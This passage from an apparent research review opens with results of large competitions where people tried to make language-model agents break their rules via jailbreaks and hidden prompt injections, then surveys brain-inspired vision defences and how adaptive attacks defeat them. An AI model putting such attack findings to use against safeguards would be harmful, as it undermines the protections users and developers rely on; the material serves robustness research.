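Unlike fixed tests, large competitions let thousands of people adapt their attacks to each model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in early 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of task. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but was not correspondingly more robust. Overall, more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but vulnerability differed widely between models of similar capability, such as o3-mini and o4-mini.

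*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that tested 13 models on prompt injections that also had to stay hidden from the user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability again correlated only weakly with robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable even though it was the easiest to attack.

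Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, and skilled participants did better than average. The rates rank the models only roughly, because participants chose which ones to attack and how hard to try. Developers rarely publish the sizes of such models or the details of their safety training, so the competitions can show that scale hasn't been enough to prevent successful attacks, but not how much it contributed.

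### More computation per answer

Developers can also scale the compute a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, without any adversarial training. This held mainly for tasks with unambiguous rules; with harmful requests, attackers could still find wordings that the rules did not clearly forbid. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split in open models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%, but barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. If the attacker can read the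 reasoning, longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to reveal a secret or write something dangerous. When such lapses in the reasoning counted as failures, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20%. The 2025 competition found only a marginal benefit from reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one for o3-mini. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when the model was already fairly robust, which may explain the mixed results; differences in model size did not explain the pattern.

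## Does training on brain recordings reduce adversarial sensitivity?

Researchers have trained networks on recordings of brain activity to make the networks' internal responses to pictures more like those in the brain of a mouse, monkey or person. These networks are usually somewhat harder to fool than networks of the same design trained on labels alone. But in the one direct comparison, training on brain recordings improved robustness only about a thirtieth as much as adversarial training did.

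### How recordings enter the training loss

A network that learns from both labels and recordings minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{neural}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{neural}}$ measures how far the network's internal responses are from the recorded ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the recordings get. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers need another way to compare the network's responses with the recordings.

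Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, compared how similar pairs of pictures look to the brain and to the network. They recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In each experiment, the mice saw 5,100 greyscale ImageNet pictures. If $r_i$ lists the neurons' responses to picture $i$, and $\bar r$ is their average over all pictures, the neural similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ is

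$$S_{ij}^{\text{neural}} = \frac{(r_i - \bar r)\cdot(r_j - \bar r)}{\|r_i - \bar r\|\,\|r_j - \bar r\|} .$$

This is 1 if both pictures move the neurons' activity away from its average in the same direction, and −1 if they move it in opposite directions. Neurons that respond consistently to repeated pictures get more weight. The same formula applied to the network's features gives $S_{ij}^{\text{net}}$, and the neural loss for the pair is

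$$L_{\text{neural}} = \big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{net}}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{neural}})\big]^2 .$$

The arctanh function stretches the scale near its ends, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 incurs a penalty about 50 times as large as one between 0 and 0.05. Li and colleagues used training to select which of five layers should resemble V1, and the result was nearly always a single early layer.

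Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the mice saw most pictures only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, accounting for the animal's pupils and running speed. They calculated the similarities from these predictions, which were less noisy than the recorded responses.

Other groups give the classifier a second output that predicts the brain's response to each picture. The neural loss is then the squared error of that prediction:

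$$L_{\text{neural}} = \big\| h(z(x)) - g(x) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z(x)$ stands for the features that both outputs share, $h$ is the layer that turns them into a predicted response, and $g(x)$ is the target. Li and colleagues argue that this is a looser constraint, because $h$ can stretch and rotate the features to fit the target. Two networks could predict the same brain activity while representing pictures quite differently.

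*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) used this method with recordings of 458 V1 neurons from two macaques that had seen 24,075 pictures. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used functional MRI, which infers neural activity from changes in blood oxygen. Its main results rely on one person's responses to 8,859 photographs. Both groups first trained a network to predict the recordings, then used its predictions as the targets $g(x)$. This gave them a target for every picture in the classifier's training set, including pictures not shown in the experiments.

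### How large is the gain?

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. They then looked for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test pictures that would fool the network. The table gives the medians.

| Training | ℓ∞ change | In brightness steps | ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Labels and similarities from another artificial network | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
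| Labels and shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Labels and real mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | 7.4 | – |

Training on the real recordings raised the median ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network by 36%, but left it below one brightness step (1/255). More than half of the pictures therefore fail at a budget of 1/255, and robust accuracy at the usual 8/255 is probably close to zero. Fooling the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues took changes more than eight times as large. Li and colleagues took that figure from work on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, so it isn't exactly comparable with the results for their greyscale networks, but differences in the test are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

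They point out that adversarial training optimises resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, while their method improved resistance under both norms without using any attacked pictures. Once the recordings exist, training takes about twice as long as usual, which is much less than ten-step adversarial training takes. They suggest combining the two methods, which would be a useful experiment because a small gain on top of adversarial training would matter more than the same gain on a network that fails at 1/255.

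Training on recordings helped much more against random noise, raising accuracy at the highest noise level from about 20% to about 50%. Safarani and colleagues tested no attacks, only 14 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage on small greyscale ImageNet pictures. Their network did better than an ordinary one on nine of the 14, but not on weather effects such as fog and snow. An earlier network with a fixed model of V1 as its first stage had also gained least on weather. These results show that V1 recordings can help with damage absent from the training pictures, but they are not evidence of resistance to attacks.

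Adversarial robustness may improve so little because the loss compares the network with the brain only on ordinary pictures. It doesn't directly constrain how the network responds to $x + \delta$, a picture that an attacker has changed, so the network has to become stable indirectly, by learning features that happen to be stable. *Robust CLIP*, by contrast, trains an encoder to keep its representation stable under the worst permitted change. Li and colleagues expected neural responses to barely change when an attack leaves the percept unchanged, but they didn't show their mice any attacked pictures.

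### Recordings from later in the visual system

V1 responds mostly to simple local features. Activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, much later in the visual system, predicts very accurately which objects a primate will recognise. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from IT in six macaques and fine-tuned networks to make their late layers respond more like IT.

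They based their loss on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also compares similarities between pictures. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ in the network, and $M_{ij}$ their similarity in the brain, each calculated as a dot product of responses with the average removed. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}} .$$

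CKA compares the two sets of similarities and is 1 if they are proportional, so the network and the brain don't need the same number of units.

The fine-tuned networks varied in how closely they matched IT recordings from animals not used in training. Networks that matched more closely were more robust to adversarial attacks, and their mistakes on individual pictures were more like people's. This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks, because the researchers deliberately made the networks more IT-like. However, they also varied the fine-tuning conditions, which could explain some of the association.

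Dapello and colleagues also used a very weak attack, PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/1020. This is a quarter of one brightness step and one sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Such a small budget can reveal differences between networks that would all fail at 4/255, but those differences may disappear at the larger budget.

The gains carried over to pictures with different image statistics, but not to object categories missing from the recordings. This is a serious limit for a general-purpose classifier. If the benefit extends only to recorded categories, researchers would need recordings that cover all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The result also weakens the idea that the network had learned a general, primate-like way of seeing, which should have helped with the missing categories too.

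The same limit may affect the networks that Shao and colleagues trained on human recordings. The team chose 50 ImageNet categories that closely matched what their participant had seen. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, the gains were smaller. They suggest that the tiny CIFAR-100 pictures were too different from the photographs used in the scanner, but a poorer match between the categories could also explain the smaller gains.

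### Which brain areas help most?

Shao and colleagues trained seven copies of a ResNet-18, each on predicted responses from a different visual area of the same person's brain. They then attacked the networks with PGD under the ℓ∞ norm at a range of budgets. Robustness increased roughly in the order in which the areas process a picture:

- V1 and V2, the earliest areas, gave similar, modest gains;
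- V4, an intermediate area, gave a larger gain;
- the lateral occipital, ventral occipital and posterior parahippocampal areas, which respond more to whole objects and scenes, gave more still;
- the temporal occipital area (TO) gave the largest gain.

The ordering was similar with recordings from three other people. It also held when the researchers used the trained networks to generate captions and attacked those. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, again reports that guidance from later areas produces more robust networks. It summarises each network's accuracy across several attack budgets as the area under the curve.

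TO's top ranking is hard to interpret. TO is sensitive to motion, and researchers have studied its role in object recognition less than that of the other areas. It also had the cleanest signal and the most accurate predictor network, so its advantage may come from better data rather than its role in vision, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. Functional MRI is also too slow to separate V1's first response to a picture from later feedback from other areas, so even the gain from V1 may partly reflect later processing.

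The robustness measure makes the size of the gains unclear. It divides each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose one network classifies 80% of pictures correctly when they are clean and 40% under attack, while another gets 60% and 36%. The second scores 0.60 and the first 0.50, although the first classifies more pictures correctly in both cases. If training on brain recordings lowers clean accuracy, this measure can exaggerate the benefit of that training.

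Shao and colleagues conclude that guidance from the brain is superior to conventional methods, but the conventional method they compared it with is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that makes a network's output vary more smoothly. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay and found that, at similar levels of smoothness, the brain-guided networks better withstood adversarial examples made for an ordinary network. The brain-guided networks also relied more on shape when a picture combined, for example, the outline of a llama with the texture of broccoli. These differences are interesting, but weight decay is a weak baseline. To support the claim of superiority, the researchers would need to compare brain guidance with adversarial training at the same budgets.

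### Does the signal have to come from a brain?

A second training target might help simply by making it harder for the network to fit the labels in the easiest way. All three groups that trained networks on V1 or human recordings tested this with mismatched targets, and their results differ.

When Li and colleagues shuffled the similarities between pictures, training still produced more than half of the improvement in ℓ∞ tolerance and half of the improvement in ℓ2 tolerance. Correctly matched recordings raised ℓ∞ tolerance by only a further 13% and ℓ2 tolerance by 18%. Safarani and colleagues found that shuffled responses gave no benefit against image damage. Shao and colleagues trained networks on mismatched targets from V1, mismatched targets from TO, and targets from an untrained network. All three were about as easy to attack as a network trained on labels alone.

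The type of shuffling may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used a shuffled similarity matrix, which gives each pair of pictures an arbitrary target that the network can still be trained to match. Shao and colleagues paired each training picture with the predicted response to another, randomly chosen picture. If the pairing keeps changing, the network can do little better than predict the average response, so the extra target hardly constrains its features. Shao and colleagues' control rules out an effect of brain-like noise but is a weaker test of whether an arbitrary constraint would also help.

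None of these controls shows that an informative target has to be biological. Li and colleagues tried a closer substitute, features from the layer of an artificial network that best matches V1. These helped less than the mouse recordings, but the network had been trained in the ordinary way, so it had little robustness to pass on.

Safarani and colleagues used a robust artificial teacher instead. They trained a network on damaged pictures, recorded its responses to undamaged ones, and used those responses as targets for a new network. The new network was not trained on any damaged pictures, yet it came close to its teacher's robustness in most cases. Responses to undamaged pictures can therefore transfer robustness even when they come from an artificial network rather than a brain. It is less clear whether this works as well for adversarial robustness, because both networks were tested on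 damage fixed in advance.

A direct test of what recordings contribute would train one network on brain responses and another on an adversarially trained network's responses to the same pictures. If the second network resisted attacks as well as the first, there would be little practical reason to use brain recordings. Attias (2024) tried a related approach, using the similarity loss of Li and colleagues without large-scale recordings, but tested the resulting networks against black-box attacks, not white-box ones.

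### Do brain-trained networks just ignore fine detail?

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur. Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail, which an attacker can easily disturb. Training on brain recordings might therefore make networks more robust by making them rely more on low frequencies. If so, blurring the training pictures could have the same effect and would be much easier than collecting brain recordings.

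Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*. They also considered the "human channel", a narrow band of middle frequencies that people appear to use to recognise objects. They used attacks adapted to each network to measure which frequencies it relied on. Networks trained on later brain areas relied more on low frequencies and the human channel, and less on high frequencies.

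They then gave networks the same preferences without any recordings, either by filtering the training pictures or by adding noise that made particular frequencies less useful. Neither method improved adversarial robustness or made the networks' representations more human-like.

This is good evidence that a preference for low or middle frequencies is not enough to make a network robust. The preference might still help in combination with something else the network learns from the recordings. Researchers could test this by training a network on recordings while preventing the shift towards lower frequencies, then measuring how much of the gain in robustness remained.

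Safarani and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for monkey V1 by a different method. They took a noisy picture $x_0$ and looked for a picture with limited total contrast that produced nearly the same response in the trained layer $f$:

$$\min_x \|f(x) - f(x_0)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\|_2 \le r .$$

When $r$ is small, the search can't reproduce the whole picture, so it concentrates contrast in the patterns to which the layer is most sensitive. Near $x_0$, each independent pattern in the picture keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\gamma)$ of its strength, where $\lambda$ measures the layer's sensitivity to that pattern and $\gamma$ depends on the limit. A pattern with $\lambda = 9\gamma$ keeps 90%, and one with $\lambda = \gamma/9$ keeps 10%.

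The reconstructions from the monkey-trained network had less background noise and stronger edges around objects than those from an ordinary network. To test whether frequency alone could explain this, Safarani and colleagues adjusted the original noisy picture to have the same strength at every frequency as the reconstruction. The adjusted picture still had more noise and weaker edges than the reconstruction, so the network was doing more than filtering out fine detail. On 70 pictures, its reconstructions also had more contrast in the regions most likely to attract a person's gaze, but the researchers stress that this does not show that a focus on those regions caused the robustness.

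### Could the attacks have missed something?

Gradient masking is less of a concern here than with many defences, because the recordings affect only training. Shao and colleagues removed the output that predicts brain activity before attacking the network, which left an ordinary ResNet-18 with different weights. The network has no rounding, randomness or other component that an attacker would have to get around.

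They also ran AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and found the same ordering of brain areas. AutoAttack's robustness estimates have rarely been far off for plain networks, so gradient masking probably does not explain the ordering. An attack designed for these networks, such as one that searches for changes to the features that training made more brain-like, would still be a useful check.

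Their evidence from smoothness is weaker. They measured the largest loss gradient that PGD could find near each picture, and networks trained on later brain areas generally had smaller gradients. But small gradients can also result from gradient masking or smaller class scores.

Li and colleagues tested their networks thoroughly for the time. For ℓ∞ attacks, they ran PGD with up to 200 steps and seven step sizes, keeping the best setting. For ℓ2 attacks, they used a method that follows the boundary between the right answer and a wrong one. Later tests added six attacks and two more norms, including ℓ0, which counts how many pixels change.

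Their argument against gradient masking is less convincing. They report that ℓ0 attacks worked equally well on all the networks and infer that masking is unlikely. But the caption to the same results contradicts the first claim by listing ℓ0 among the norms under which training on recordings increased robustness. Even if ℓ0 attacks did work equally well, they use different methods from ℓ∞ attacks, so their success wouldn't show that the gradients used by PGD were reliable. The stronger evidence against masking is that modest gains appeared under several kinds of attack, tuned separately for each network.

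### Would more recordings help?

Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets to increase the gains. This is plausible, especially if robustness extends only to recorded categories, but the evidence is currently stronger for cleaner recordings than for more of them. When Li and colleagues trained on the raw mouse responses instead of the predicted ones, resistance to random noise did not improve as much. Their main experiments averaged similarities over eight recording sessions, but similarities from a single session gave qualitatively the same resistance to noise. Resistance to noise also improved steadily as they gave the recordings more weight in the loss.

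Matching the brain more closely does seem to help. Safarani and colleagues trained 60 networks, using 12 balances between classification and predicting V1, with five random starts each. The networks that predicted V1 better also coped better with damaged pictures. In a regression that controlled for clean accuracy, the effect of predicting V1 was about 200 times as large with real recordings as with shuffled ones. But the study varied the balance between the two tasks rather than the amount of data, and the damaged pictures were again not adversarial.

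The human recordings would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could train predictor networks on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 of the photographs, use each to guide the same classifier, and measure robust accuracy at standard budgets. A steady rise would give some idea of how many recordings a useful defence would need. Even the full set is tiny compared with the roughly 300 million distinct generated pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues used to train their best network. Each new recording also requires an animal or a person to look at a picture.

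## Do brain-inspired designs and curricula withstand adaptive attacks?

Brain recordings are expensive, so some researchers instead use what neuroscientists already know about vision. They copy a property of real neurons into the network's design, or choose training images that push the network towards more human-like vision. Most of the reported gains have shrunk under stronger attacks. In the clearest case, accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A simulated visual cortex has done better, but only against image changes much smaller than the standard limits.

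### Neurons that are fully on or fully off

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to many small input changes adding up in a weighted sum. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, pointed out that real neurons rarely compute such sums over many inputs. A neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, whose membranes contain switch-like channels. Because of these channels, only about 10 to 100 inputs can add up linearly, and many parts of the dendrites are far below or far above their threshold. This makes it hard for a small change in the input to spread.

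To get a similar effect in an artificial network, Nayebi and Ganguli trained its neurons to saturate, meaning that their output barely responds to small changes in their input. One common type of artificial neuron passes its weighted sum $z$ through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is flat at both ends. Its slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $z = 0$ and shrinks towards zero on either side. They added the slopes of all the neurons to the training loss:

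$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \sigma(h_i^l)\big(1-\sigma(h_i^l)\big),$$

where $h_i^l$ is the weighted sum of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. They raised the coefficient $\lambda$ gradually during training. ReLU neurons, which output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, are flat only when they are off, so for these the penalty was the output itself.

They tested the networks on MNIST digits with FGSM, the one-step attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The table gives accuracy under attack.

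| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| ReLU | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Convolutional | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks outperformed networks trained on FGSM examples, even though they were trained without any attacked pictures. They lost at most about three percentage points of clean accuracy. Attacks with many steps were not much more successful. In some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, even 30 million steps did not fool the sigmoid network.

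### Why the attacks failed

Within days, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) showed that the gradients were probably at fault. Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated networks and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of these gradients were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network.

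Suppose a neuron has a weighted sum of 40. Its output differs from 1 by about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, a difference too small for the computer to store, so the output is rounded to exactly 1 and the slope is computed as exactly 0. FGSM changes each pixel by ε times the sign of its gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of zero doesn't change. On 97.9% of the pictures, every pixel had a gradient of zero, so FGSM left the picture unchanged.

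A saturated neuron may still be easy to flip. If it adds up 784 pixels with weights of size 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.25 can shift the sum by up to 196, ignoring the limits on pixel values. That is enough to take the sum from 40 to well below zero. Training can increase saturation just by making the weights larger, but this gives no protection. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the sum to 400 but also raises the attacker's largest shift to 1,960.

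Brendel and Bethge recovered the gradients by replacing $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(gz)$, for a small $g$, only while computing the gradient. With $g = 0.1$, the neuron above outputs 0.98 instead of 1, but the sigmoid's slope is now about 0.018, which the computer can handle easily. They used this gradient to alter the picture, then gave the altered picture to the original network. In the ReLU network, the final class probabilities were saturated, so they scaled down the class scores instead.

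| Saturated network | Clean | Plain FGSM | FGSM with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

They did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. But their networks matched the published ones in clean accuracy and resistance to plain FGSM, and roughly matched them in weight distribution, so it was up to the defenders to show that any robustness remained.

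The original experiments also contained a warning sign. In the search that failed after 30 million steps, the formula puts no limit on how far the picture may move. An ordinary picture of a 7 would therefore have been a solution, because the network recognises most 7s. Since the search missed even these solutions, its failure isn't evidence about whether small changes can fool the network.

Nayebi and Ganguli also made an argument that does not depend on gradients. Saturated networks have a few very large weights and many near zero, and the strengths of connections in the brain are distributed similarly. Concentrating the weights this way reduces how far an ℓ∞ attacker can shift a weighted sum, because that shift is limited by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For 784 weights with a Euclidean length of 1, this sum is 28 if the weights are all equal and 1 if all but one are zero. In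 a simple linear classifier, drawing weights from the saturated network instead of the ordinary one increased the change needed to fool the classifier by as much as 300%.

However, their calculation uses the weight vector as the input, so concentrating the weights also concentrates the picture, which doesn't happen with real pictures. The networks that Brendel and Bethge broke had similarly concentrated weights, so any protection such weights provide was too weak to matter at a budget of 0.25.

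### A simulated visual cortex

A more serious attempt copies a whole stage of the visual system. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNets in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They replaced the first layers of ordinary convolutional networks with a fixed model of V1, called the VOneBlock.

The VOneBlock begins with 512 Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. Up to a constant, each filter has the form

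$$\exp\!\Big[-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{u^2}{\sigma_u^2}+\frac{v^2}{\sigma_v^2}\Big)\Big]\cos(2\pi f u+\phi),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the distances across and along the stripes, $f$ is the number of stripes per unit of distance, $\phi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set the size of the patch. The researchers drew these values at random from published measurements of neurons, and training never changes them.

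Half of the filters then act like the simple cells of V1, keeping positive responses and setting negative ones to zero. The other half act like complex cells. Each computes $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$ from the responses $a$ and $b$ of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so it detects stripes regardless of their exact position.

Finally, the block adds noise. Across repeated viewings, the variance of a real neuron's response is about equal to its mean. The model reproduces this with

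$$r = z + \sqrt{z}\,\xi ,$$

where $z$ is the response before noise and $\xi$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match the number of spikes that a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, which averages 0.324 when there is a picture to respond to. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. The noise stays on both in training and in use.

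They trained the rest of the network in the ordinary way and attacked it with PGD at six budgets, two for each of three norms. The table gives the average accuracy over these attacks for a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 and three comparison models.

| Network | Clean | Average under attack | Noise, blur and similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
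| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Noise and stylized pictures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training without having to attack every training picture, and its clean accuracy was much higher. But the near-tie depends on the small attack budgets, which were 1/1020 and 1/255 in ℓ∞, while the usual ImageNet budget is 4/255. At these budgets, the VOneNet loses over 20 points from its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained network loses only 10, but the VOneNet starts higher. Larger budgets would favor the adversarially trained network.

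### Attacking a network whose answers vary

Noise in the network makes PGD harder to run properly, because the gradient changes each time. An attacker can average it over several draws of the noise:

$$\hat g = \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y;\, \xi_j).$$

This works because the formula for $r$ keeps the random part $\xi$ separate from the response $z$, so the gradient can still be computed through the noise. The random error in $\hat g$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$ as $k$ grows.

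An ℓ∞ attack needs only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the true gradient at a pixel is 1, and the noise gives individual estimates a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging ten draws raises this to 85%, and averaging 128 gives the right sign almost always. PGD would make some progress even with single draws, because errors at different steps partly cancel.

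Dapello and colleagues used ten draws at each of 64 steps. Compared with one draw per step, this lowered accuracy at 1/255 from 36.4% to 30.3%, and average accuracy over all six attacks from 52.8% to 51.1%. On a smaller set of 500 pictures, they tried many step sizes and up to 128 draws per step, which lowered accuracy at 1/255 from about 29% to 26%. Increasing the steps to 1,000 lowered it by another half a point, and random restarts didn't lower it further. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.8% at 1/255.

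This is more thorough than most tests of brain-inspired networks. The researchers also checked that larger attack budgets reduced accuracy further, eventually to zero, and that attacks with many steps worked better than those with one. Passing such checks does not prove that a network is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that defences based on noise often owe most of their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients and remain vulnerable to stronger or specially designed attacks.

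### How much of the gain comes from the noise?

Dapello and colleagues ran experiments in which they removed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Effect on accuracy under attack (points) | Effect on accuracy with image damage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| No filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 |
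| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| No filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Filter settings drawn evenly instead of from measurements | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Without noise, the VOneNet's accuracy under attack falls to about 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary ResNet-50's. Adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the VOneNet's combined gain on attacks and corrupted images. The V1 filters and the noise evidently work better together than separately.

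The result in the bottom row weakens the biological interpretation. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the same range, instead of from the measured distributions, made no detectable difference to accuracy under attack. Having varied Gabor filters seems to matter, but matching the proportions found in real neurons does not.

Noise could help by disrupting the attack or by training the later layers to tolerate disturbed input. To separate these effects, Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept over half of its robustness gain. Without noise, it gives the same answer every time and has ordinary gradients, so randomness can't be hiding them from the attack. An attack that follows the boundary between right and wrong answers left this version's accuracy nearly the same as PGD did. This is the best evidence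 that part of the VOneNet's robustness is real.

### What happens at the usual budgets

Even the researchers' own attack brings the VOneNet close to random guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They estimate that it withstands changes about four times as large as an ordinary ResNet-50 does for the same accuracy. But an ordinary network fails at around 1/255, and four times that is no more than the usual budget. The VOneNet would be near the bottom of a standard leaderboard whether or not the gradients are reliable.

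Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the VOneBlock in front of a small three-layer network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tried a front end not based on neural recordings, the wavelet scattering transform, which uses a fixed set of wavelets (localised waves at several scales). They added noise of constant strength to its output and tuned only that strength.

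| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, weaker noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, stronger noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

(The adversarially trained network scores far below the CIFAR-10 records because it is so small.)

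Under PGD, the VOneBlock's accuracy is slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Su and Kempe still call its robustness genuine, because a plain network scores zero. The wavelets do better at similar clean accuracy, although they were not tuned to match monkey V1. This suggests that the robustness comes from combining a suitable fixed transform with noise, and that V1 is only one source of such a transform.

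The noise also has to suit the transform. The VOneBlock had almost no robust accuracy under PGD when noise of constant strength replaced its neural noise. The wavelets did better with constant noise, and their robust accuracy dropped to 4.1% when the noise grew with the response.

The last column shows that AutoAttack, a standard test, was much weaker than plain PGD on every noisy network. Using AutoAttack alone, one would conclude that the VOneBlock slightly outperforms adversarial training and that the wavelets beat it by more than 13 points. PGD reverses both results. One likely reason for AutoAttack's weakness is that it can stop as soon as the network gives a wrong answer, even if noise caused the mistake and the network gets the same picture right on the next try.

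The PGD results are the ones to use because they are lower, but they are still only upper bounds on robustness. When Su and Kempe leave out the noise, the wavelets lose all their robustness and gain 20 to 30 points of clean accuracy. An attack designed more carefully around the noise might therefore lower the wavelets' scores further.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* raised another doubt about VOneNets. It had to drop all seven from its AutoAttack comparison because the attack would not run on them. It attributes this to the networks altering or masking their gradients, which means earlier results may have overestimated their robustness. The failed runs produced no robust accuracy, and the study doesn't estimate how large the overestimate might be. RobustBench excludes randomized networks because AutoAttack is unreliable on them, so trouble with a noisy VOneNet is not surprising.

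AutoAttack can be adapted for randomised networks. Croce and Hein ran it on several randomised defences, averaging over five runs because the results varied, and always found lower robust accuracy than the defenders had reported. The simplest useful experiment for VOneNets would be to train one with noise, switch the noise off, and run the standard AutoAttack on it at several perturbation budgets.

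### Adding the retina

The eye and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the brain, process visual signals before they reach V1. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) built a fixed model of these stages. It adjusts each part of the picture to the local brightness, then applies filters that compare the centre of a small region with its surroundings. One of its two pathways also evens out differences in contrast.

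They trained networks with the new block, the VOneBlock, or both in sequence on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the improvement in average accuracy on damaged pictures, as a percentage of the ordinary network's accuracy.

| Front end | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina only | 12.7% | 13.7% |
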